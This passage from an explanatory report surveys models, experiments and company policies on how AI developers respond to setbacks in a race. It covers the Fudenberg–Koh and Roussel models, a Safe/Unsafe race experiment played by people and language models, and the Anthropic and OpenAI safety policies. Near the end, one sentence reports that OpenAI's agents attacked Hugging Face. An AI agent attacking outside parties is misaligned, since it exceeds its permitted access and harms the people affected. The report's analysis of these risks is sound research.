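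This assumption is reasonable if the danger comes from a capability that no system has had before, such as the ability to escape human control, but much less so if it comes from careless handling. A laggard could cause a disaster with an older system by skipping tests or letting somebody steal it. The firms in this model choose only how fast to go and can't cut corners at a given speed, so the model excludes by assumption the gamble that worried Stafford and colleagues.

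### A setback to one of two pacing firms

The leader is the firm whose behavior can become dangerous. The table shows the effects of setbacks of different sizes on two firms that are pacing on the threshold, with an effective hazard of 0.9. The figures are calculated from the paper's formulas, and expected profits are multiples of each firm's rate of earnings before the setback.

| Setback | Leader | Laggard | Total disaster risk | Leader's expected profit | Laggard's expected profit |
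|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | paces | paces | 0% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | paces | races, level after 0.2 units of time | 0% | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| 0.2 | paces | races, level after 0.4 units of time | 0% | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| 0.4 | races forever | races forever | 100% eventually | 0.51 | 0.15 |

A small setback only delays the laggard. A setback larger than about 0.29 ends the truce and makes disaster certain in the long run, with an 80% chance that it happens within one unit of time. At that gap, the leader earns 2.4 times as much as the laggard.

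The leader gives up on pacing because its rival keeps gaining on it, and a wider gap takes longer to close. Per unit of its current profit, letting the rival catch up is worth 0.40 to the leader when the two are level, 0.37 at a gap of 0.1 and 0.34 at a gap of 0.4. Racing forever is worth 0.345 at every gap. The two values are close in this example, but switching from pacing to racing raises total disaster risk from zero to certainty.

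The truce is more stable when the technology is more dangerous. In the next table, the rate of disaster is assumed to be the same at every distance above the threshold.

| Effective hazard | Smallest setback that starts a race | Leader's profit at that gap, as a multiple of the laggard's |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | any | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 1.1 |
| 0.75 | 0.13 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.29 | 2.4 |
| 1 or more | none | – |

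Faster safety research has a similar effect. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the two cutoffs fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.4 and 0.8. A technology with a hazard of 0.9 then exceeds both, so the leader on the threshold waits for its rival no matter how far behind the rival has fallen.

A leader that is already above the threshold races forever at smaller gaps. In the example from the first table, a leader 0.2 above the threshold does so if the gap is more than about 0.24, instead of 0.29. Sometimes the leader races further and then pauses. In another of the paper's examples, where safety research moves at 0.9 of full speed, a leader above the threshold races a little further and pauses until its rival is level, and then both wait for safety research. Fudenberg and Koh prove that a wider gap never makes a racing leader pause, and can only move its stopping point further out or remove it.

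These results apply to the pacing equilibrium. In the racing equilibrium, a setback to the laggard does not change either firm's speed or the total disaster risk.

In another version, the threat of a permanent race sustains pacing. Both firms keep to the threshold as long as both have always done so, and they race forever after any departure. Taken literally, this rule would turn even a tiny setback into a permanent race, because a firm that loses some of its capability has left the agreed path. Real firms would presumably make an exception for a data center fire, but they might not if they couldn't tell whether the rival had really lost its work.

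Under some conditions, both firms can do better by taking turns racing than by pacing. This works when a firm's profit grows quickly enough during its own turn to outweigh discounting and the risk of disaster. The firm that is behind waits because it expects its turn to come. Here too, if either firm breaks the arrangement, both race permanently.

### Hidden capabilities

AI companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, so rivals learn of their progress late. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay between developing a capability and deploying it, and only deployed capabilities earn profits, create danger or become visible to the rival. During the delay, a firm can race unnoticed and build a lead of 1 − g times the length of the delay. The rival will race once it finds out, but the lead is permanent.

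With the parameters used above and a constant rate of disaster (the hazard), firms can sustain pacing if cheating is noticed within 0.09 units of time at a hazard of 0.6, 0.27 at 0.75 and 0.61 at 0.9. At a hazard of 1 or more, they can sustain it however long the delay, because cheating is too dangerous to be profitable even when nobody notices. Below 0.5, firms don't pace even without secrecy. The paper suggests that outside evaluators with access to a company's internal models, such as the research organization METR, could shorten the delay.

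The paper solves this version only for firms that start at the same level, so it doesn't show the effect of a setback. Secrecy would probably make the leader less willing to wait for a laggard, because the leader couldn't see when the laggard had caught up and might be overtaken.

### When stopping is permanent

In *Racing to Ruin*, which the same two economists published in July 2026, a firm that stops can never start again. Both firms start level and advance at the same speed, so a gap appears only when one of them stops. The danger comes from advancing the frontier, so it ends once both firms have stopped, even though they keep the technology and its profits. It is as if a disaster were waiting at some unknown level of technology, and the first firm to reach that level would trigger it.

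If its rival has stopped, a firm continues as long as the percentage growth rate of its own profit exceeds the rate of disaster. Continuing for a moment raises all its future profits by the percentage its profit grows in that moment, but risks a disaster that would destroy all of them.

In one of the paper's examples, firms compete for market share and a more advanced firm gets a larger share of a larger market. With the paper's numbers (a market growth rate of 0.3, a share sensitivity of 1 and a rate of disaster that starts at 0.2 and grows by a factor of exp(0.4) per unit), the frontier ends up between 1.91 and 3.47 in every equilibrium. At 3.47, a firm can stop knowing that its rival will see this and stop too. A firm would stop at 1.91 if its rival had never left the starting point, and it goes further the more advanced its rival is. By the paper's formula, total disaster risk is 44%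 at 1.91 and 78% at 3.47.

A setback has the opposite effect on the leader here. Suppose one firm has stopped at a level of 2. The other will continue to 2.79, with a 34% chance of disaster along the way. If a setback pushes the stopped firm back to 1, the leader stops at 2.33 and the chance falls to 15%, because the leader already has most of the market and so has less to gain from going further.

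Two differences between the models explain this. The laggard in *Racing to Ruin* can't resume development after stopping, so the leader doesn't have to race to keep it from catching up. In that model, the leader's percentage gain from further progress also shrinks as its market share grows, whereas in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* it is the same however far ahead the leader is. If *Racing to Ruin* used the same profit formula as the September paper, a setback to the stopped firm would not change when the leader stops.

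When market share is very sensitive to technology, a firm may even choose to be the laggard. In one equilibrium, it stops first and stays behind permanently. Stopping early gives its rival less reason to continue, so the danger ends sooner. This resembles the odd result in Armstrong and colleagues' model that a close laggard gains from its own setback, but here the laggard keeps earning from what it has already built.

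### A laggard with little to lose

Both models assume the laggard cannot cause a disaster while it is behind, and dropping that assumption changes the prediction. Suppose the leader has stopped for good, the laggard is still working, and the laggard's work carries a constant disaster rate of 0.9 per unit of progress, even below the frontier. The numbers below are calculated from the market-share example with only this change.

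| Laggard's gap | Percentage growth in its profit per unit of progress | Laggard's choice | Chance that it causes a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | stops | 0% |
| 1 | 103% | continues until the gap is 0.41 | 41% |
| 2 | 118% | continues until the gap is 0.41 | 76% |

A developer that is level with the leader stops because the growth rate of 0.8 is below the disaster rate of 0.9. Once it falls one unit behind, its market share is small, so each step forward increases its profit by a larger percentage. It also has less profit to lose in a disaster. The bigger the setback, the longer it keeps going, and the higher both its own risk and the total risk.

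This is a gamble in the usual sense, although the laggard cuts no precautions to make it. Unlike the frustrated laggard in Stafford and colleagues' model, its position never becomes hopeless, because its work costs nothing and always wins back some customers. The result doesn't hold under the profit formula in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where a step forward increases profit by the same percentage at any gap. Whether a real laggard would gamble this way depends on whether it can win back customers faster than the leader can gain them, which researchers could measure.

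### Slow news and low trust

*Racing to Ruin* also covers firms that learn about a rival's stop only after a random delay. In one numerical example, never stopping is an equilibrium if the delay averages more than 15 units of time. Both firms then race until the disaster happens, even though both would prefer to stop together. A shorter delay makes it safer to stop first, because the rival follows sooner.

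Firms may also suspect that a rival is irrational and will never stop. With the same parameters and an average delay of 2 units, every equilibrium ends in disaster if each firm believes there is less than about a 9% chance that the other is rational. Above about 17%, two rational firms are unlikely to race forever. Between these thresholds, the outcome depends on which equilibrium they expect. The thresholds are low because a firm gains a great deal in this example if its rival stops.

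When trust is limited, faster news about a rival's actions can destroy an equilibrium in which both firms stop at once, because each firm is tempted to keep racing until it has confirmed that the other has stopped.

The model contains no setbacks, but one could matter by affecting how much firms trust each other. For example, a firm that blamed its rival for an attack might become less confident that the rival would ever stop.

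### Pause or race: the moratorium model

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a large setback ends the truce because the leader races ahead. In the May 2026 model by Roussel and colleagues, the laggard can end the truce. Two states each choose once between pausing, which carries no risk of disaster, and racing, which carries a 15% risk if the racing state wins.

A safe victory is worth 1 and a disaster is worth −C, where C is the harm from losing control of the technology and can exceed 1. A rival's safe victory is worth 1 − e. Roussel and colleagues call e the winner's advantage, and it plays the same role as enmity in the other models.

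If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)), where σ measures uncertainty about the technology and is the inverse of decisiveness. A state that races against a pausing rival performs as if it had 0.15 more capability.

Suppose e = 1, σ = 0.1 and C = 3. For the laggard, winning by racing is worth 0.85 − 0.15 × 3 = 0.40, and losing to a leader that pauses is worth 0. If the leader pauses, the laggard's options are:

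| Gap | Chance of winning if it pauses | Chance of winning if it races | Payoff from pausing | Payoff from racing | Laggard's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 38% | 73% | 0.38 | 0.29 | pauses |
| 0.30 | 5% | 18% | 0.05 | 0.07 | races |

Since winning by racing is worth only 0.40, the laggard races if racing multiplies its chance of winning by more than 2.5. Racing roughly doubles that chance when the gap is 0.05 and almost quadruples it when the gap is 0.30. The laggard therefore starts racing after a setback that widens the gap from 0.05 to 0.30, and its own risk rises from zero to 15%.

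With these numbers, racing multiplies the laggard's chance by at most about 4.5. If C is above roughly 4.2, the laggard pauses alongside a pausing leader at any gap, so no setback will make it gamble. This threshold for C falls to about 2.5 if σ is 0.2, and to about 2.6 if σ stays at 0.1 and enmity is 0.7. A laggard that fears a disaster enough, or minds defeat little enough, is therefore not dangerous in this model even when it is far behind.

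### When both states pause

The leader's choice changes in the other direction. At a gap of 0.30, it pauses whatever the laggard does, because it will probably win anyway. At a gap of 0.05, it pauses only if it expects the laggard to pause, unless C is above about 6.4.

A joint pause is stable if C is high enough to keep the laggard from racing. The minimum is about 1.6 when the states are level, 2.2 at a gap of 0.05, 2.8 at 0.1 and 3.9 at 0.3. Each setback raises this minimum, up to a limit of 4.2, and so makes a pause harder to sustain. The table shows the stable outcomes before and after a setback, calculated from the paper's payoffs.

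| Cost of disaster, C | Gap 0.05 | Total disaster risk | Gap 0.30 | Total disaster risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | both race | 15% | leader pauses, laggard races | 2.7% |
| 3 | both pause, or both race | 0% or 15% | leader pauses, laggard races | 2.7% |
| 5 | both pause, or both race | 0% or 15% | both pause | 0% |

The setback's effect on total risk depends on what the states were doing before. If they were racing, it lowers the risk, because the leader stops racing and the reckless laggard seldom wins. If they had managed to pause together, it can end the pause. At C = 5, the setback helps by removing the bad equilibrium, because the leader now pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard has no reason to fear that the leader will race.

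A medium-sized setback can raise total disaster risk more than a large one. At C = 3, a gap between about 0.12 and 0.14 is wide enough to make the laggard race but too narrow for the leader to pause while the laggard races. Both race, and total disaster risk is 15%. A setback that widened the gap from 0.05 to 0.13 would therefore move both developers from pausing to racing. Once the gap is wide enough for the leader to pause even though the laggard races, total risk falls to about 8%, and it keeps falling as the laggard's chance of winning shrinks.

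Roussel and colleagues list several limits of the model that produced these figures. In the model, the laggard can't pause first and race later, or continue with more precautions. The race also ends when one state succeeds, although the loser might go on to build its own system. Ending the race there makes the model too optimistic about a laggard that is far behind, since that laggard would still be racing after it had lost.

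The value of C is also what a government believes it to be, so outsiders cannot look it up. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost has risen since 2023, citing warnings by researchers, opinion polls and new government safety institutes. Most of the polls are American, and they show little about how a government that had just lost months of work would weigh a disaster against defeat.

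Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that a disaster shared by both competitors cancels out when each decides whether to deploy first, so C does not affect the decision. Because the model's players are identical, it cannot show how a laggard responds to a setback.

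## Experiments on players who fall behind

In the models described so far, a laggard works out its best response to a wider gap. Real people may not, so researchers have also put volunteers into races to see what they do. The experiment closest to the AI race models is reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, which Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han published in July 2026. The evidence that laggards gamble is weak, although the paper's title suggests that they do.

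### The model behind the game

The game comes from an evolutionary model in *To regulate or not*, by Han and three colleagues. Two developers race to complete a number of development steps, and in each round they choose whether to work safely or unsafely. Unsafe work is s times as fast and avoids the cost of precautions, but the developer may lose everything it has earned. The probability of this loss is p if the developer always works unsafely, and p/2 if it does so half the time.

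In this model, 100 simulated developers race in pairs. A developer tends to adopt the strategy of another that has earned more, rather than calculate a best response. Each developer can always work safely, always work unsafely, or start safely and then copy its rival's last move.

When the race is short and the prize is large, the outcome depends on s, how many times faster unsafe developers work, and p, the chance that an unsafe developer loses the prize. Two unsafe developers do worse than two safe ones if p is above 1 − 1/s, because they earn the prize at s times the rate but keep it only with probability 1 − p. Safe strategies spread through the population only if p is above 1 − 1/(3s). With s = 1.5, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, all developers would be better off if everyone were careful, but unsafe work spreads because an unsafe developer beats a safe one. Han and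 colleagues get the same thresholds when the developers share the harm.

None of the three strategies depends on the gap between developers. A developer that lost some of its progress would keep the same strategy and finish later, so the model doesn't allow it to respond by gambling or dropping out. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) vary only how many rivals each developer faces. They find less unsafe development when a few developers have far more rivals than the rest.

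### The rules of the experiment

Domingos and Han recruited volunteers through the website Prolific, matched them in anonymous pairs and asked each to play a company in a technology race. In every round, the two players chose between Safe and Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5 steps. Each player earned 1 point if both chose Safe and 2 points if both chose Unsafe. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the Safe player 0.6.

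The race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, it had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player with more steps won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

Players that won or tied the race could also lose all their earnings from it, and choosing Unsafe more often raised this private risk. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. If the maximum was 60%, a player that chose Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% risk. Domingos and Han call this penalty a setback, although it doesn't widen the gap.

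The table gives a player's average earnings if neither player ever changes its choice.

| Maximum private risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Always Unsafe against always Safe | Always Safe against always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

At 60%, a player's better reply is to match the rival's choice, whether Safe or Unsafe. But players can also react to each other. A player who chose Unsafe once and Safe afterwards would stay half a step ahead of a rival who always chose Safe, and win with hardly any risk. So always choosing Safe is never part of an equilibrium in the wider set of strategies that Domingos and Han analyse.

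When the maximum risk is 90%, a player can do better by staying behind. A player who chooses Safe in the first round and Unsafe from then on, against a rival who always chooses Unsafe, stays half a step behind for the whole race. Over nine rounds the player earns 16.6 points and keeps them all, because it never wins. The rival wins 118.4 points but has only a 10% chance of keeping them, so its expected score is 11.8. In most of the models a laggard wants to catch up, but in this version of the game it may have good reason not to.

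### The predictions that failed

Before collecting data, Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected players to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected a player's general attitude to risk, which they measured by having each player pick one of six gambles, to predict how often that player chose Unsafe.

Neither prediction held. Excluding the first round, participants in both groups chose Unsafe 56% of the time, and their choice of gamble barely predicted how they would play. Domingos and Han added the group with a 10% maximum after seeing that people didn't behave as their original model predicted. This group chose Unsafe 64% of the time, significantly more often than the other two.

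Other differences between the groups complicate this comparison. The researchers collected the data for the 10% group later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. In regressions that control for nationality and other characteristics, the difference between the groups is no longer statistically significant.

The evolutionary model also fit the data poorly. With strong imitation, it predicts Unsafe choices 99% of the time when the maximum risk is 10%, 98% at 60% and 2% at 90%. To bring it closer to the data, Domingos and Han had to make imitation so weak that the model's players choose largely at random.

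### The result on falling behind

After both predictions failed, Domingos and Han looked for other patterns, and the result on falling behind comes from this exploratory analysis. They used a regression on 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, from the second round onwards, to estimate how the odds of choosing Unsafe depend on what happened before.

The clearest pattern is that players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. The odds were about 1.8 times as high as when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round and were level.

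The effect of the gap is much less clear. In the regression that controls for a player's first-round choice, the coefficient on being one step further ahead is −0.296 (p = 0.048), which is barely significant at the usual 0.05 level. Without that control, it is −0.238 (p = 0.113), which is not significant.

These coefficients apply only when both players chose Safe in the previous round. The regression also includes a positive interaction of 0.466 (p = 0.011) between the gap and the player's own last choice, which reverses the gap's effect for a player who has just chosen Unsafe. Adding up the published coefficients gives the effect of being one step behind in each situation.

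| Previous round | Change in odds of Unsafe when one step behind, with first-round choice | Without first-round choice |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose Safe | 34% higher | 27% higher |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | 8% higher | 4% higher |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | 16% lower | 19% lower |
| Both chose Unsafe | 19% lower | 22% lower |

If a level player has a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe, 34% higher odds mean a 57% chance. The top row supports a modest gamble. The bottom two rows point to the opposite effect, although the regression table doesn't give enough information to tell whether their totals differ reliably from zero.

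Participants chose Unsafe 58% of the time, so the situation in the top row arose in a minority of cases. Domingos and Han also ran regressions that assume the gap has the same effect after every combination of moves. The coefficient on being ahead is slightly positive (0.106 or 0.065), so players who were behind were, if anything, a little more careful, but neither coefficient is significant at the usual level.

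The experiment gives limited support to the prediction that laggards gamble, mainly for those that have been careful until now. The pattern in the bottom rows could come from players who tried to catch up, failed and became discouraged. But giving up this way would be strange, because a player with no hope of winning this game does better by choosing Unsafe.

### How the laggards fell behind

All players started level, and a gap could open only when one chose Unsafe and the other Safe. Any player who was behind had therefore chosen Safe more often than their rival. But a developer that loses half a year of work in an attack may have been as reckless as the leader.

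The estimated effect of falling behind can be biased in either direction. If cautious people fall behind and stay cautious, laggards will look careful even if falling behind makes each of them bolder. Controlling for the first-round choice, which partly measures a person's caution, increases the estimated effect, as we would expect if this were happening. But a player usually falls behind because its rival has been choosing Unsafe, and people copy their rivals. The regression includes only the rival's last move, not the whole history, so some of the apparent response to the gap could be imitation. Domingos and Han warn that their estimates are associations and don't show what one round's choices cause in the next.

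The experiment also can't measure total disaster risk, because an accident hurts only the player who caused it, and only if that player wins or ties. A laggard with no chance of catching up never faces this penalty and earns 1.4 points more per round from Unsafe than from Safe. Laggards in this game therefore gain from taking risks even when they aren't gambling on a win, whereas the risk of a shared disaster can make such a laggard careful.

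Players also could not leave the race. Discouraged laggards had to keep choosing between Safe and Unsafe, so the experiment provides no evidence about whether they would have quit.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Domingos and Han, had language models play the same game. The main comparison used seven models: GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano from OpenAI; Gemini 3 Flash, 3.1 Flash-Lite and 3.5 Flash-Lite from Google; and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 from Anthropic. Each model ran ten races against a copy of itself at each level of maximum risk.

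Over the first five rounds, the people in the earlier experiment chose Unsafe 56% of the time. GPT-5.4-nano was closest, at 54%. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe only 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22% and Claude Opus 5 33%, while the Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. People also differed from one another much more than copies of any one model did. Claude Opus 5, for instance, chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%.

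The AI models differed in whether the gap between players helped predict their next choice. In a statistical model of people's choices, the rival's last move carried 48% of the weight and the gap carried 14%. For GPT-5-nano the gap carried 44%, but GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe so rarely that the statistical model could not identify those choices better than chance. For Claude Opus 5 the gap carried no weight. But copies that make the same choices stay level, so this doesn't show how Opus 5 would act if it fell behind.

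In races with three to five players, Pham and colleagues compared the two OpenAI models by rank. In some of these races, the prompt described the company's executive as more or less willing to take risks.

| Model and prompt | Unsafe when leading | Unsafe in the middle | Unsafe when last |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, no description | 20% | 30% | 33% |
| GPT-5-nano, very willing to take risks | 63% | 54% | 50% |
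| GPT-5.4-nano, no description | 84% | 85% | 87% |

With no character description, GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was behind, but when described as a risk-taking executive, it took fewer risks when behind. Pham and colleagues think this reversal may be a selection effect, because copies that choose Unsafe more often are more likely to be in the lead. GPT-5.4-nano hardly responded to its position. Across the models the researchers tested this way, changing the description from very cautious to very bold raised the rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, far more than rank did.

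A model can respond sensibly to the gap only if it can work out what the gap is. Pham and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules but only 37% of those that required working out the current state of the race. This model was not among the seven, several of which are far more capable, so the test doesn't show whether they could track the state of the race. For now, the language-model results support neither a gamble nor exit as a general response.

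### Laboratory patent races

Older experiments measured laggards' effort rather than their risk-taking. *Racing with Uncertainty: A Patent Race Experiment* (Zizzo, 2002) tested the Harris and Vickers model it is named after, in which the leader invests more than the laggard and both invest more as the gap narrows.

Zizzo found that investment mostly did not vary with the gap in the way the model predicts. Leaders did not invest more than laggards, as long as the laggards were not very far behind, and the race did not turn into a monopoly as the gap widened. Level competitors did invest more near the finish, but players in general invested more as they made progress, whatever their rivals were doing. In the working paper's abstract, Zizzo concludes that the evidence gives the theory "only limited support".

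Laggards kept investing about as much as leaders, which is evidence against exit as a response to a moderate setback. The result doesn't show what players do when they are far behind. It also doesn't show whether laggards gamble, because investing more is not the same as taking fewer precautions.

Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, came closer to testing a setback that players don't cause themselves. They paired players at random and gave one player in some pairs a head start. Players also learned from each other's research. Average effort was highest when the players were level, lower for leaders and lowest for laggards. Players who started behind were less likely to win.

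This result matches the older patent-race theory and is evidence that lagging players slow down, which is a step towards exit. But a player who starts behind has not lost anything, and someone who worked for a lead and then lost it may respond differently. In this experiment too, players chose how much to invest, not how carefully to work.

Gaining knowledge from rivals made players invest more in the next round. If AI developers respond the same way, a laggard that can learn from the leader's published work would be less discouraged by a setback than one that can't.

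### Weightlifters and professional teams

Professional athletes provide evidence from real competition. Weightlifters must announce the weight they will attempt before each lift, so researchers can separate the risk an athlete chooses from the result. A heavier lift is worth more if it succeeds but is more likely to fail.

Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, found that athletes just behind the leaders took the most risk. Their working paper, *Risk taking and performance in multistage tournaments*, found that risk-taking rose from first place to sixth and then fell. Leaders also failed more often than the weights they announced would suggest, and an athlete in first place was over 30% less likely to succeed with the announced weight than one in tenth.

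This pattern matches the frustrated laggard in Stafford and colleagues' account. It supports the idea that laggards gamble after a small setback and become cautious after a large one. In a 2017 article for the World Economic Forum, Genakos illustrates the same behaviour with a drug company that turns to riskier projects because it is behind in a patent race.

The comparison with AI has limits. Rank depends on strength as well as luck, so lower-ranked athletes may differ from higher-ranked ones in ways that affect how they choose weights. A failed lift also harms nobody else, so the study, like the theories about choosing a long shot, covers only risks to one's own result. It can't show whether a lifter would take the same chance if dropping the bar disqualified everyone.

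Other professional competitors don't show the effect. *Leading effect risk taking and sabotage in two stage tournaments* uses a natural experiment, a real competition whose rules gave teams unequal starting positions. Theory predicted that trailing teams would take more risks in the final stage because they had nothing to lose, and that leaders would work harder or sabotage their rivals to protect their position. The data supported none of these predictions. This is evidence against assuming that laggards always gamble, though teams may respond differently from an athlete who decides alone.

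### An experiment with an imposed setback

To test the effect of a setback properly, an experimenter would have to assign setbacks at random. Pairs could play the race game for three rounds. The computer would then randomly choose one player in every pair and, in a random subset of pairs, take away some of that player's steps. The chosen players in the other pairs would lose nothing. Since chance alone would decide who had a setback, any later difference between the two groups of chosen players would come from the setback.

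The experiment should vary the size of the setback. A player who switches to Unsafe gains half a step per round on a Safe rival, and about six rounds remain on average after the third. A loss of 1 step is therefore easy to make up, and a loss of 3 steps can just be made up in that time. A player can make up a loss of 6 steps only if the race lasts at least 15 rounds, which happens about one time in ten. If the frustrated-laggard account is right, Unsafe choices should rise after the smaller losses and fall after the largest.

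The payoffs would also have to change so that Safe and Unsafe earn the same in each round, leaving speed as the only reason to choose Unsafe. Each Unsafe choice by either player could carry a 2% chance of a disaster that ends the race and leaves both with nothing. If both players chose Unsafe for nine rounds, the chance of a disaster would be about 30%. The experimenter could report the laggard's rate of Unsafe choices separately from the share of races that end in disaster, and would also see whether the leader became more careful.

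The game could charge a fee for every round and let players quit. The loser would receive a smaller prize whether or not it quit, and the size of that prize would set the level of enmity. A prize of 10 points out of 100 would correspond to an enmity of 0.9, and 50 points to 0.5. In some pairs, the leader would not learn about the setback, because the models predict that the leader's knowledge of it affects the total risk.

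Such an experiment would need more people than the existing one. In Domingos and Han's data, the share of Unsafe choices had a standard deviation of about 24 percentage points across participants. An 80% chance of detecting a rise of 10 points would therefore require about 90 chosen players per condition. Three sizes of setback and a comparison group would take 360 pairs, or 720 people, and detecting a rise of 5 points would take four times as many. These are minimums, because players have fewer rounds left after a setback and their behaviour would vary more.

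Some pairs could learn that the computer took the steps away by accident, and others that the rival paid to have them removed. Models in which only the current gap matters predict no difference between the two groups.

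## What lagging AI developers have done, and what safety policies say about rivals

Evidence on how real AI companies respond to setbacks is observational, because no one can set a randomly chosen company back by half a year. Companies have published rules about what they will do if a rival is careless or far behind, and several have publicly fallen behind or chosen to slow down. Only some of this conduct fits the race models.

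### Anthropic's rule: delay with a big enough lead

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has had a voluntary safety policy since September 2023. Early versions committed it to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, makes the promise to delay depend on rivals. The new promises cover "highly capable" models, which then meant roughly those that could fit two years of AI progress into one.

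| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| All competitors with such models have strong safety measures | Match or exceed them, and delay until it does |
| A competitor has a better precaution that would cost Anthropic no more to adopt | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
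| The race is close, or Anthropic is behind, and a competitor is careless | No promise to delay |

Anthropic does not list the last situation. It is what the other three leave out.

Roussel and colleagues' model produces almost the same pattern, since its leader will usually pause regardless of what the laggard does only if the gap is wide. In the Armstrong model with public information, the leader's precautions fall to zero as the gap closes. Anthropic, by contrast, keeps a minimum set of precautions whatever its rivals do, such as filters that block help with biological weapons.

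Under this rule, a setback to a rival would push Anthropic toward more care, as it does the leader in most of the models. But a hidden accident would not have this effect, because Anthropic needs "clear evidence" of its lead. If Anthropic suffered the setback itself and lost its lead, its promise to delay would no longer apply. If all its rivals were careful, it would still have to be at least as careful as they were, even from last place, which on paper rules out the gamble. If one of them were careless, Anthropic would be free to choose whether to take it.

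Anthropic's reason for the change is that if one careful developer stops while others carry on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The total-risk formula shows when this is true. Suppose Anthropic's risk is 10%, a rival's is 50%, and each wins half the time, so that total disaster risk is 30%. If Anthropic pauses, its own risk falls to zero but its chance of winning falls to 20%, and total risk rises to 40%. If the rival's risk is 12% instead, the same pause lowers total risk from 11% to 9.6%. With these invented numbers, pausing raises total risk only when the rival's risk is above about 17%. The argument therefore holds only if the rival is considerably more reckless than Anthropic, and Anthropic itself would judge whether that is the case.

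GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes a second justification for the change, which is that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that it had reached a higher capability threshold, since doing so could trigger expensive precautions or even a pause. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written by someone who pushed for the change inside the company, adds that the old promise was always weaker than it looked, because Anthropic could revise it if other developers made no similar commitments.

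The rule has since shifted slightly toward pausing. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause even when the policy did not require it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July, goes a little further, adding that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the promises don't cover. This statement isn't binding, but it does describe what Anthropic did a few months later.

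### OpenAI's rule: adjust if a rival is careless

When OpenAI updated its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025, it wrote that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". The trigger is the rival's release, not how far ahead or behind OpenAI is. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed. It would also publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. According to Fortune (2025), critics attacked the clause, among other points.

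The closest match among the models is the simulated developer in *To regulate or not* that starts out safe and then copies its rival's last move. OpenAI's version is milder because OpenAI promises not to lower its safeguards all the way to a rival's level. If every developer had this clause and kept to it, none could cut its safeguards below another's, so safeguards would never start to fall. But one developer without the clause could lead all the others to lower their safeguards to just above its own level.

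The condition about overall risk also gets easier to meet as the rival's system gets more dangerous. Suppose the rival's unprotected system carries a 50% chance of disaster, and OpenAI's own independent risk rises from 10% to 20%. The total risk rises from 55% to 60%, half the ten-point increase there would be if OpenAI were alone. OpenAI would decide whether a five-point increase was meaningful.

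A setback to OpenAI would not trigger the clause by itself. But a laggard is more likely than a leader to face the situation the clause describes, because the first company to release a dangerous capability at least temporarily leads in that capability.

OpenAI has since published a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which covers its legal duties in California and the European Union and keeps the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so the clause may change.

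### Chinese developers under export controls

The clearest setback imposed on AI developers is the US restriction on selling advanced chips to China. The US government introduced it in October 2022 and tightened it a year later, after Nvidia designed slightly slower chips that complied with the first version. The restriction reduces the laggard's speed more than its knowledge. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a laggard whose learning has stopped for good waits if enmity is moderate and gambles if it is high.

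Chinese developers are behind, but not by much. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes a more recent estimate by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that American companies are "rarely more than 6-12 months ahead". Amodei is not a neutral source, since he supports the controls and runs a competitor, but his range falls within Epoch's. Neither estimate shows how wide the gap would have been without the controls.

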